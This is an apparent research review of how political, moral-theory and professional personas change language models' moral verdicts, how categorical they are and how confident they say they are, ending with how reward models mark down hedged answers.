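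Some of the hardening happens when the persona is written, because graded survey answers become categorical instructions. If a respondent rated a politician at 10 or below out of 100, the persona said "You hate" that politician, and a rating of 90 or above became "You love". Michailidis and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a survey makes people take positions on things they rarely think about, and the persona then includes every position as if the person cared about it all the time. To test whether other interests would reduce political polarization, they added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest, but the polarization didn't fall. As they removed the political statements, the personas divided more over soccer, which suggests that a model acts on whatever strong preference its prompt contains.

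Most of this study is about politics, but calling people selfish or dishonest is a moral judgment of their character, and applying that judgment to every member of a party is close to categorical. The personas could also answer "don't know", but the researchers left those answers out when they calculated the gaps, so the gaps don't show how often a persona declined to judge. Because the code is public, someone could rerun the study and count the "don't know" answers at each step to see whether party identity makes a model less willing to suspend judgment. The survey had no comparable questions about character, so nobody knows whether the respondents behind these personas would have been as harsh.

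A bare political label can have much less effect when the model writes freely. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to political posts in place of 1,186 real users of X, and compared each reply with the user's own. The model was given only the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's profile and 30 of their posts in the other. When DeepSeek played Republican-leaning users, about 45 percent of its replies were recognizably pro-Republican with the label alone, and 95 percent with the posts. For users whose own posts were mostly neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent.

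In their replies to posts, some models also used markers of partisanship, such as hashtags and emojis, more often than people did. About 4 percent of the human replies contained a hashtag and 13 percent an emoji, while Mistral used each in over 49 percent of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. The models tended to caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

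None of this measures moral judgment, and the prompt limited replies to 100 characters, which leaves little room for a caveat. Still, Nudo and colleagues have pairs of human and model replies to the same post. Counting hedges, conditions and concessions in pairs of similar length would show whether the models dropped qualifications that the users had made. The contrast between the two conditions also suggests that a single word such as "conservative" may seem to have a large effect in the Moral Machine results partly because a forced choice exaggerates a slight preference.

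### A caricature or a committed person?

A more charitable reading is that the personas are accurate and the researchers compared them with the wrong people. Someone who introduces herself as a conservative probably cares more about politics than the average conservative voter. A model given the prompt "You are a conservative person" may reasonably infer a committed conservative, and its answers should then differ more from a progressive's than survey averages do.

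The two studies that matched personas with individuals count against this reading. Michailidis and colleagues compared their personas with the respondents they were based on, so a "strong Democrat" persona was measured against people who had called themselves strong Democrats. The warmth gap was still 15 points too large. In Nudo and colleagues' experiment, models portrayed users with mostly neutral posts as partisans. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also found exaggeration, but its comparison was weaker. Chatbots told to represent Democrats or Republicans expressed more extreme views on green consumption than actual partisans did, but those partisans were a general sample, not an especially committed one.

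All three of these studies concern political attitudes. For the driverless cars and the Reddit quarrels, the charitable reading remains open, because neither study compared its personas with people who hold the identity strongly. A test would put the same dilemmas to three groups of people:

- ordinary conservatives and progressives
- conservatives and progressives who say their politics is central to who they are
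- people of any politics whom the researchers ask to answer as a typical conservative or progressive

If the personas matched the committed partisans, the charitable reading would be right. If they matched the people playing a part, the models would have reproduced a stereotype people already share. This is plausible because Graham and colleagues found that liberals, moderates and conservatives all exaggerated the moral differences between the two sides, and that liberals and conservatives exaggerated even their own side's values. A gap wider than in any of the three groups would suggest that the models introduced their own exaggeration.

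The test would need to collect verdicts from both people and models, along with explanations in their own words, how sure they are, and what change in the facts would alter each verdict. A persona could give the same verdict as committed conservatives on every dilemma and still misrepresent them if the conservatives attach conditions to their verdicts and the persona does not.

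## Models told to follow a moral theory

A prompt can tell a model to judge as a utilitarian, a deontologist, or a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. This supplies the moral views directly, whereas a political label leaves the model to infer them. These prompts come closest to giving a model a moral identity. They also allow a test of absolutism in the strict sense, because someone who holds a rule without exceptions gives the same verdict however high the stakes.

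### Raising the stakes of a lie

Suppose a visitor asks a nurse which room a patient is in. The nurse can tell the truth or say that the patient has gone home, and silence would give the room away. The lie would cost the visitor a wasted four-hour journey. An experimenter puts the case to a model 100 times at each of five levels of stakes and counts how often it chooses to lie. Here are invented results for four personas:

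| What the lie would prevent | Strict deontologist | Moderate deontologist | Utilitarian | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiring ten-minute chat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| A quarrel that ruins the patient's week | 1 | 2 | 97 | 40 |
| A beating | 1 | 5 | 98 | 50 |
| The patient's murder | 1 | 98 | 99 | 60 |
| The murder of everyone on the ward | 1 | 99 | 99 | 70 |
| *Decisiveness* | 49 | 48 | 48 | 12 |
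| *Responsiveness* | 0 | 98 | 97 | 40 |

Decisiveness is the average distance of the five figures from 50. Responsiveness is the last figure minus the first. The strict deontologist, the moderate deontologist and the utilitarian are about equally decisive, but only the strict deontologist is absolutist about lying. The moderate one thinks a duty gives way once breaking it would prevent something terrible enough. The two deontologists look nearly the same until someone's life is at stake, so an experiment that uses only everyday dilemmas can't distinguish them.

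Psychologists have a related method called process dissociation, which uses two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, a harmful act would do more good than bad, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other, the harmful act would do more bad than good, so rules and outcomes agree. The method usually calculates two scores:

U = P(reject harm | agree) − P(reject harm | conflict)

D = P(reject harm | conflict) / (1 − U)

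U measures how much outcomes matter, and D measures how strongly the rule affects the answer when outcomes don't settle it. A model that rejects every harmful act has U = 0 and D = 1. A model that rejects all harmful acts when rules and outcomes agree, but only 60 percent when they conflict, has U = 0.4 and D = 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. A model can therefore get the highest deontological score and still make many exceptions, so only a U near zero suggests absolutism.

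In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method on 124 people who discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o set up as either a deontologist or a utilitarian. After people talked to the deontologist, their inclination to follow rules (D) rose, and their responsiveness to outcomes (U) did not change significantly. The study scored only the people, but a researcher could also score the two versions of GPT-4o on the same dilemmas.

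### How circumstances move a model without a persona

A persona can make a model absolutist only if the model wasn't absolutist already. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* provides a baseline for 22 models. The researchers used 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not deceive". They added one of three details: the benefits of breaking the rule, the suffering it would relieve, or a personal tie to the people it would help. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save some hostages. The added detail is that the killing could prevent further crimes, that the hostages are screaming, or that they are "your family".

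Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In dilemmas about deceiving, stating the benefits raised that likelihood by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 5.3 for suffering and 2.7 for personal ties. In dilemmas about cheating, stating the benefits made almost no difference (0.4 points across 27 dilemmas). The models may treat the rule against cheating as nearly absolute, or the benefits in those dilemmas may have been too small to matter.

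These averages don't show how many verdicts reversed, so the researchers also counted reversals. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were categorical, in that they were rarely close to 50–50 on the original dilemmas, but they weren't absolutist, because they often reversed their verdicts when the benefits or the suffering were spelled out. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others did.

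This test is milder than the one with the nurse because the researchers tried to change only what the dilemma emphasized, not the outcomes. A model that doesn't react to a reminder might still react to higher stakes. Ignoring personal ties also isn't clear evidence of rule-following, because a strict utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, so a utilitarian persona should ignore them too.

### Questions worded in a theory's terms

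In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether three small models stay consistent when the wording of a question changes but the theory behind it doesn't. They wrote four scenarios and, for each of the three theories, three versions of the question. The prompts didn't name the theory or give the model an identity, so the experiment tests theory-laden wording alone.

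In one scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One deontological version of the question said that this lie violates "the universal duty to always tell the truth". Another said that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both ended by asking whether this was morally correct.

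An absolutist about lying would condemn the lie in both versions. When asked about the universal duty, Llama 3.1 8B answered that the lie could be "a morally justifiable act of compassion". When asked the other version, it weighed honesty against harm without reaching a verdict. In this example, at least, framing the question in terms of duty did not produce an absolutist answer.

Nokhiz and colleagues used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into formal logic, then checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The paper's headline contradiction rate of 78 percent comes from a single case, the deontological questions about the mother with dementia, in which 7 of the 9 pairs were contradictory. Across all four scenarios, the rate for deontology was 25 percent. The paper gives averages of 22 percent for utilitarianism and about 14 percent for virtue ethics, but its results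 for individual models and scenarios average 19 and 8 percent.

Some of these contradictions are doubtful. The right choice depended on motives and consequences in one of Llama's answers about the mother, and on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term consequences in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as inconsistent because motives and consequences are facts and weighing is an obligation, but a person could easily accept both. Some versions also asked about opposite acts, as the two quoted here do, so a change in emphasis is natural.

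A model that contradicts itself when only the wording changes isn't applying a rule without exceptions, but a low rate of contradiction doesn't show that a model is applying such a rule.

### Endorsing a theory and answering political questions

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to assigning a moral identity. They had 12 models endorse or reject a moral theory and then take the Political Compass Test, which has 62 political statements and no neutral answer. The test scores economic and social views separately from −10 to 10. Positive scores mean right-wing on economics and authoritarian on social issues.

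The main version of the prompt presented questionnaire answers as the model's own moral orientation. The questionnaires for utilitarianism and deontology had six dilemmas each, and the answers given for the model either all agreed or all disagreed with the theory. In other versions, the answers belonged to someone else, and the model had to predict that person's politics or act as a political strategist trying to win their vote. A final version dropped the questionnaire and told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected the theory.

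The shift in the table below is the average score when models endorse a theory minus the average score when they reject it. To measure consistency, Yuan and colleagues represented each model's shift as a vector, scaled the vectors to the same length, and averaged them. The average vector has length 1 if every model moved in the same direction and length near 0 if the directions were scattered.

| Prompt | Utilitarian shift (economic, social) | Consistency | Deontological shift (economic, social) | Consistency |
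|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 2.35, 1.95 | 0.75 | −1.49, −0.68 | 0.36 |
| Another person's answers | 2.81, 2.82 | 0.70 | −1.08, −1.46 | 0.32 |
| Strategist seeking a vote | 3.50, 4.60 | 0.93 | −1.47, −1.65 | 0.24 |
| Theory stated directly | 1.29, 1.03 | 0.22 | −2.15, 0.89 | 0.44 |

With the questionnaires, the utilitarian shifts are large and consistent, while the deontological ones are weaker and more scattered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because deontology has many duties and utilitarianism has a single goal. The last row is evidence against that explanation, because deontology had the larger and more consistent effect when the prompt stated the theory directly. The weak results for deontology may have more to do with the six dilemmas, which perhaps didn't convey the theory well. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how far the models' brief reasons drew on the theory.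 Deontology averaged 2.12 when the answers were the model's own and less than 2 when they were someone else's.

A model's politics can shift without becoming more extreme. Most models were left-wing and libertarian when they rejected utilitarianism, and endorsing it moved them to the right. With the models' own answers, only one of the 12 crossed the middle of the economic scale, so most were more moderate on economics when they endorsed utilitarianism than when they rejected it.

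Yuan and colleagues also counted how often the models chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The models, particularly more capable ones such as GPT-4o, did so most often as strategists. This doesn't fit well with the idea that adopting an identity makes a model's judgments more categorical, because the strategist doesn't hold the theory. The model may be exaggerating what a utilitarian voter wants to hear. Because the researchers also tested each model without a moral prompt, they could check whether the models chose the strong options more often when they endorsed a theory themselves.

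The researchers also compared the models with people. People who gave mostly utilitarian answers scored 0.77 points further right on economics than people who mostly didn't, while the gap for models was 2.35. On social issues, the gap was about the same for models and people. The economic gap may be larger for models partly because the models' answers were utilitarian throughout, while people's answers were mixed.

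Models also differ in whether they take up a theory at all. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, prompted three models with each theory and then gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The scores of GPT-4o and Mistral 7B changed a lot, while those of Claude 3 Haiku hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku's steady scores don't show that its moral judgments are firm, because in a separate experiment with no theory prompt, it was the easiest of eight models to persuade to change its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas.

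### Rules and character in Japanese and English

If a moral theory hardened judgments in a general way, its effect should survive translation. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, ran over 600 simulations with four models in Japanese and English. In each one, ten copies of a model talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator put them under growing pressure, including sexual pressure and threats of exclusion. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to each other, or write a private monologue. Fukui compared four instructions:

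- No ethical instruction, only "You are a member of this group."
- A list of four rules that the model "must strictly follow", such as not pressuring other members.
- Similar rules with a reason for each.
- A description of the model as "a thoughtful, empathetic person" with good judgment.

The main outcome was a "dissociation index", which is high when a model writes a lot in private and uses many protective and few sexual words. In Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, the bare rules raised the index by 0.80 standard deviations compared with no instruction, and adding reasons to the rules lowered it by 0.68. The description of a good person raised it by 0.63 compared with no instruction. In English, the same three differences were 0.15, −0.26 and 0.00. None of the 18 comparisons in the other three models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and four showed noticeable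 differences in the opposite direction.

Even the Japanese result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fukui seems to have tested his hypotheses on the same data that suggested them. He says the result fully replicates an earlier study, but the Llama simulations come from that study.

The index doesn't measure verdicts, so its rise in Japanese and its failure to rise in English are both weak evidence about absolutism. Two of Fukui's other measures are more relevant. The first is how often a model kept to the same value, such as protecting autonomy, from one dilemma to the next. Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about equally high. The second is how many phrases a model used that state a condition, take another person's perspective or raise an alternative. Fukui counted around 45 of these for Sonnet and 9 for Llama, so he interprets Llama's consistency as rote repetition and Sonnet's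 as principle. However, Sonnet wrote far more than two of the other models did, and Fukui had no comparable record of length for Llama, so longer answers could explain some of the gap.

Those phrases ("if … then", "another option would be") are much closer to the conditions and competing reasons of a graded judgment than ordinary hedges are. Fukui averaged them over all four instructions, but his data are public. Counting the phrases separately for each instruction, and adjusting for length, would show whether models state fewer conditions when they are given a list of rules or a moral character.

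### Separating the identity from the instruction

Fukui's prompts also illustrate the main difficulty with all moral-theory personas, which is that the model may simply be following instructions. The list of rules comes with an instruction to follow them strictly, so strict answers would comply with the prompt. The description of a good person adds that goodness is "the accumulation of thoughtful, situational judgment", so flexible answers would comply too. Similarly, the prompt "You are a deontologist" calls for answers based on duties, so a model that then refuses to lie to the visitor is doing what it was told. Its refusal is no evidence that having an identity makes a model categorical as a side effect.

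Models are good at following a moral theory when told to. Before Lyu and colleagues let people talk to their two versions of GPT-4o, a validation study confirmed that each version reliably argued from its assigned theory. Instructions that don't assign an identity can also make a model less flexible. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to "focus on the fundamental ethical rules and legal boundaries involved" and not to speculate about the greater good. Spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule had normally made this model more likely to break it, but with the instruction, the average shift was negative. The researchers seem to have compared these answers with answers to the original dilemmas without the instruction, however. The instruction may therefore have made the model stricter in general, even if spelling out the benefits still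 made it more likely to break a rule.

The same researchers noticed that models barely changed their verdicts when a dilemma itself contained an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger. People's verdicts changed a lot in those cases. The comparison covers only 20 dilemmas, but it fits the idea that models treat a stated instruction as binding, whatever identity they are given.

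To separate identity from instruction, an experimenter could give the nurse's dilemma, at all five levels of stakes, to the same model under four system prompts of similar length:

1. Neither: "Read the case carefully and choose one of the two actions."
2. Theory only: "Judge the case by whether an action breaks a moral duty."
3. Identity only: "You are a person with deep moral convictions."
4. Both: "You are a deontologist. You judge a case by whether an action breaks a moral duty."

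The important comparison is between the theory alone and the theory with an identity:

effect of identity = responsiveness with both − responsiveness with theory only

Suppose responsiveness is 60 with neither a theory nor an identity, 25 with the theory only and 22 with both. The instruction to judge by duties then accounts for 35 points of the drop and the identity for 3. A study that compared only the deontologist with the baseline would report a drop of 38 points and might credit it all to the identity. Testing the identity alone can reveal an effect that the theory might hide, because if responsiveness is already close to zero with the theory alone, adding an identity can't lower it much further.

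A utilitarian persona offers a cleaner test, because under utilitarianism the wrongness of a lie depends on its consequences. If a model became less responsive to the stakes after being told "You are a utilitarian", obedience to the theory couldn't explain it. The experimenter could also make the facts uncertain, such as by saying that the visitor might be dangerous. A utilitarian nurse should weigh the possible outcomes, but she doesn't have to be sure which one will happen. If the model stopped mentioning this doubt when given the utilitarian identity, but still mentioned it when told only to apply the theory, the identity would have made it more categorical than its instructions required.

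## Stated confidence when roles and group labels appear

Few studies record how sure a model says it is when a role or group label appears. Those that do give little evidence that any identity makes a model more certain, and some suggest the opposite.

### Group labels in the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 31 versions of this problem to one small model in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* and recorded its verdict and its confidence out of 10. In 15 versions, the people were anonymous and the method of diverting the trolley ranged from pulling a lever or pressing a button to bribing a bystander or lying to the conductor. In the other 16, the method was always a lever, and labels described the people by faith, party,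 nationality, sports team, family, age, wealth or criminal record.

| What varied | Act | Don't act | No definite choice | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (15 versions) | 11 | 0 | 4 | 8.33 |
| Group labels (16 versions) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7.81 |

The model made a definite choice less often and stated slightly lower confidence when the people had group labels. This is weak evidence, because the model answered each version only once. Fisher's exact test on the number of answers with no definite choice gives a p-value of about 0.46, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. Dasdan and colleagues ran no test on the difference in confidence.

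The mechanism versions are also a poor baseline because lying and bribery raise moral issues of their own. Only one version combined a lever with anonymous people, and the model made no definite choice there either, with a confidence of 8. It gave a more committed answer in nine of the 16 labeled versions.

The drop in confidence comes entirely from answers that didn't choose. Answers in favor of acting averaged 8.45 when the mechanism varied and 8.5 when the labels did, while answers with no definite choice averaged 8.0 and 7.0. High confidence is odd for an answer that makes no choice. In the plain lever version, the model wrote that the decision "ultimately depends on one's moral and philosophical perspective" and still rated its confidence at 8. It may have been rating the argument for pulling the lever or the claim that the question has no single answer, so we can't infer from the number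 how confident it was in a verdict.

The distinction between choosing and not choosing is also unclear. Dasdan and colleagues coded the answers with AI assistance, without an independent human coder, and marked at least six of the 11 uncommitted answers as borderline. Some of these contained arguments for pulling the lever "from a utilitarian perspective" but didn't clearly recommend it.

The labels described the people on the tracks, not the model. Some labels used phrases such as "your faith", which Dasdan and colleagues take to mean the user's faith, although a model could read "your" as addressed to itself. Either way, no prompt gave the model a named religion or party to adopt.

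### Caution about groups, or the pull of a topic?

Each label appeared in two versions with the groups swapped. The table gives the verdict and the confidence for each.

| Five people against one | Original | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Your faith against another faith | No choice, 8 | No choice, 8 |
| Your party against the opposing party | Pull, 8 | No choice, 6 |
| Citizens of your country against a foreigner | Pull, 8 | No choice, 6 |
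| Fans of your team against a rival fan | Pull, 9 | Pull, 9 |
| Strangers against your sibling (swapped: your relatives against a stranger) | No choice, 7 | No choice, 6 |
| Children against an elderly person | Pull, 8 | Pull, 8 |
| Wealthy people against a homeless person | Do nothing, 8 | Pull, 9 |
| Law-abiding people against a convict | Pull, 9 | No choice, 8 |

Dasdan and colleagues offer two explanations for the less committed answers. The first is that words about identity activate internal features linked to topics such as religion or politics, and that these features are associated with less committed answers. The second is that the model learned during post-training to be cautious about judging between named groups, especially when the choice goes against someone's own group. Both could be true, and the researchers say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

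The sports versions fit the second explanation better. Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce, a tool that finds neurons responding strongly to a conversation and sorts them into clusters with descriptive titles. In both sports versions the largest cluster had a sports title, so the topic was prominent inside the model. Yet the model chose to pull the lever both times, with a confidence of 9. Developers have little reason to make a model cautious about comparing sports fans. But the clusters are only a rough guide, because sports titles also appeared for dilemmas unrelated to sport.

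The family versions don't fit as well. Relatives and strangers aren't the kind of groups a developer would worry about, but the model made no choice in either version. Loyalty could explain why it hesitated to sacrifice a sibling for five strangers, but not why its confidence was only 6 in the swapped version, where loyalty and numbers both favor saving five relatives over one stranger. With one answer per version, this may be noise.

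An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking each version many times with explicit labels, some sensitive (Catholics and Protestants) and some harmless (chess players and stamp collectors). Learned caution should affect mainly the sensitive labels. If the topic itself matters, any label with a rich vocabulary could have an effect. The experimenter could also compare the probabilities that the same model assigns to "pull" and "don't pull" before post-training, when it should lack any caution learned in that stage. Switching off the identity features inside the model would be less conclusive. A model has to recognize a group before it can be cautious about it, so both explanations predict that the model would become more committed.

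### Experts, laymen and demographic personas

Most of the evidence on how a model's stated confidence changes when it is given a role comes from questions with right answers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they estimated how many of the ten questions the persona would get right. The estimates were higher for experts and lower for laymen, while accuracy barely changed.

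The researchers summarized this with an overplacement score:

overplacement = (estimate for the role − score in the role) − (estimate for itself − own score)

Suppose a model expects to get 6 questions right and gets 5. It expects an expert to get 9, but when it plays the expert it still gets 5. The overplacement is then (9 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 3.

However, the two halves of this calculation used different prompts. To collect answers, Xu and colleagues told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To collect estimates, they told it that someone called "A" was an expert or a layman and asked how many questions A could answer. The model was predicting another person's score, and 9 out of 10 may be a good prediction for a real expert. The result shows that models predict higher scores for experts than for laymen, and that giving a model an expert role doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks, but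 not that a model becomes more confident in its own answers when it adopts the role.

Their experiment with demographic personas is a better test, because both prompts addressed the model as "you". Each persona combined a race, a gender and an age group. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores for every group, and more so for women than for men. GPT-4o's estimates were close to its actual scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that demographic cues lowered stated confidence without affecting accuracy. If any identity made a model surer of itself, one would expect stated confidence to rise. The details are less reliable, because the introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than those of other races, while the conclusion lists them among the underconfident ones.

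The way of asking also affected stated confidence when the model had no persona. On expert-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o estimated that it got 69 percent right when it answered and estimated in the same reply, but 51 percent when it only made an estimate. Its actual accuracy was 38 or 39 percent in both cases.

All three models date from the first half of 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer study, though its models are only slightly newer. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judged how relevant a document was to a web search and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each prompt set one personality trait to high or low. Highly conscientious personas were confident when right but not cautious enough when wrong. Personas low in conscientiousness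 were less overconfident, and highly neurotic ones tended to be less confident even when right. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend on the persona's traits, not simply on whether the model has a persona.

Assigning a role can also change accuracy. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical models that they were emergency physicians or nurses. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 percentage points when the models decided how urgently emergency patients needed care, but fell by about 10 points for milder cases in primary care. Confidence also matched accuracy more closely in the emergency cases and less closely in the primary care cases. Abdullahi and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, so the study can't show how confident the models would have said they were.

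Researchers also described the physician persona as "bold" or "cautious". Two models recommended emergency care more often as the cautious physician, and two did so more often as the bold one. This is partly because the words are ambiguous, since sending a patient to the emergency department can be the cautious choice. Still, describing a persona as bold doesn't reliably produce bolder decisions.

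A role can make stated confidence uninformative. In *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025), two models applied a checklist for reporting medical trials. A role-playing prompt almost removed the link between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy. If this carries over to ethics, a persona's "9 out of 10" may reflect the character more than how settled the model's judgment is.

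### How more caveats can come with a higher number

Expert roles can make answers more careful. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. It answered with no role, a generic expert role, and detailed roles chosen to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

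| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Detailed role, best selection method | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The clarity score covered how readable and direct the answers were. Answers with detailed roles were also substantially longer, and Xiao and colleagues often found extra caveats when they read them. They didn't count hedges, so it is unclear whether the answers contained more caveats per hundred words or just more words. The detailed role prompts also asked for specialist framing and a communication style suited to the field, so some of the caution may come from those instructions rather than the identity. The generic expert prompt, which had less of this instruction, scored slightly lower on safety than no role.

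In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without a role in eight mostly newer models. Answers scored higher for expert depth if they addressed trade-offs and edge cases, which help make a judgment less categorical. Adding a role raised this score by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash, but hardly changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study covered everyday and professional tasks and didn't measure hedging or stated confidence. A role also made every model worse at following explicit format instructions, by 17 to 30 points. Persona experiments that ask for a single option or a confidence number should therefore report how often the model failed to provide one.

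More careful wording doesn't have to mean a lower confidence number, because a condition narrows the claim that the number is about. Return to the nurse whose colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that she should report the error if the hospital treats honest mistakes fairly, and 35 percent sure if it doesn't. It also thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the hospital is fair. Its confidence in the flat verdict "She should report it" should then be

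0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

The model's confidence in the verdict "If the hospital is fair, she should report it" should be 0.95. This second answer is more graded than the first but has the higher number, so an experimenter who recorded only the numbers would conclude that the model had become more categorical.

A model's wording and its numerical estimate can also refer to different things. Xu and colleagues asked for a single estimate covering ten questions, with no answers alongside it. A model could expect an expert to do well overall and still qualify each answer as an expert would. But nobody seems to have found both effects in the same moral answers. The higher estimates come from science quizzes, and the extra caveats come from professional advice given by different models.

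### Does a model trust its persona's answers more?

A persona might also raise confidence by making the model treat a view as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on factual multiple-choice questions. They placed each of the four possible answers in turn in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

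The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed smaller gaps of 11 and 22 points. If the models had mainly been deferring to the user, they would have been more confident in the user's answers. Only one of the four answers could be right, but the open models' confidence in the four added up to at least 198 percent on average when the answers appeared as their own, and at least 135 percent when they came from the user.

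The researchers inserted all four answers, so the models hadn't chosen most of them. Presenting an answer as its own was enough to raise a model's confidence in it. Part of the gap may come from the wording, though, because the researchers' request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested no personas and leave open whether the bias applies to subjective questions. Whether it would apply to a persona's moral views probably depends on how the prompt introduces them. "You are a devout Catholic" contains no verdict on the nurse's case that the model could treat as its own. But in the mock interviews that Lutz and colleagues studied, the persona has already answered some questions about itself. An answer such as "I think hiding an error is always wrong" would look much like the inserted answers. With any persona,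 the model's first verdict becomes part of the conversation and could make the model more confident when someone asks again.

A persona may not make a model more confident, however, because the model may treat the persona's opinions as a character's, especially if the prompt tells it to act or role-play. Yuan and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, don't suggest a strong ownership effect either. Endorsing utilitarianism shifted models' political answers slightly less when the moral views were supposedly the model's own than when they were someone else's. But that experiment measured political positions, and a model can become more confident in a position without taking a more extreme one.

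A direct test would take one moral verdict, such as "The nurse should report the error", and place it in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, with and without a persona. The question about confidence would refer to "the answer above" every time. The effect of the persona on ownership would be

(own − user's, with the persona) − (own − user's, without it)

If the model's stated confidence with the persona were 88 for its own verdict and 70 for the user's, the gap would be 18 points. If the figures without the persona were 80 and 68, the gap would be 12, so the persona would have widened it by 6 points. The experiment should include both verdicts the persona would accept and verdicts it would reject. If confidence rose equally for both, the model would be more confident in any verdict attributed to it. If it rose only for verdicts that fit the persona, the adopted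 identity itself would be making the model more certain.

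## Training that rewards confident or hedged answers

How confident a model sounds depends partly on post-training, which happens before any user gives it a persona. Much of post-training relies on judges comparing answers. If they favor answers without hedges, the model can learn to stop hedging without becoming more reliable. There is good evidence that reward models score hedged answers lower on factual questions, but researchers have hardly studied whether reward models do the same on moral questions.

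### How a taste for confidence enters a model

Preference training usually has three steps:

1. Compare answers. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one.
2. Learn the preference. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, so that it gives each answer a score R.
3. Raise the score. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

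In the second step, the reward model learns by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer won. If hedged answers lose more often than unhedged ones, giving hedges a low score reduces the loss, even if the judges rejected those answers for some other reason.

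The third step can turn a moderate preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

Suppose a model gives a flat verdict on the nurse's dilemma 30 percent of the time and a hedged one 70 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the flat verdict one point higher. Training raises the share of flat verdicts to 54 percent with β = 1, and to 76 percent with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on chosen and rejected answers, but the judges' preferences affect the assistant in much the same way.

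### Reward models that mark down doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in 30 common ways. Plain replies such as "It's Nouakchott" averaged 4.03. Replies with an expression of certainty averaged 0.82, and replies with a hedge averaged −1.86.

This reward model therefore scored plain statements higher than statements with certainty words. Training on its scores could remove certainty words along with hedges, and counting these words might then not show how categorical the answers had become. Readers still take plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment, 25 participants relied on plain answers nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on answers with certainty words.

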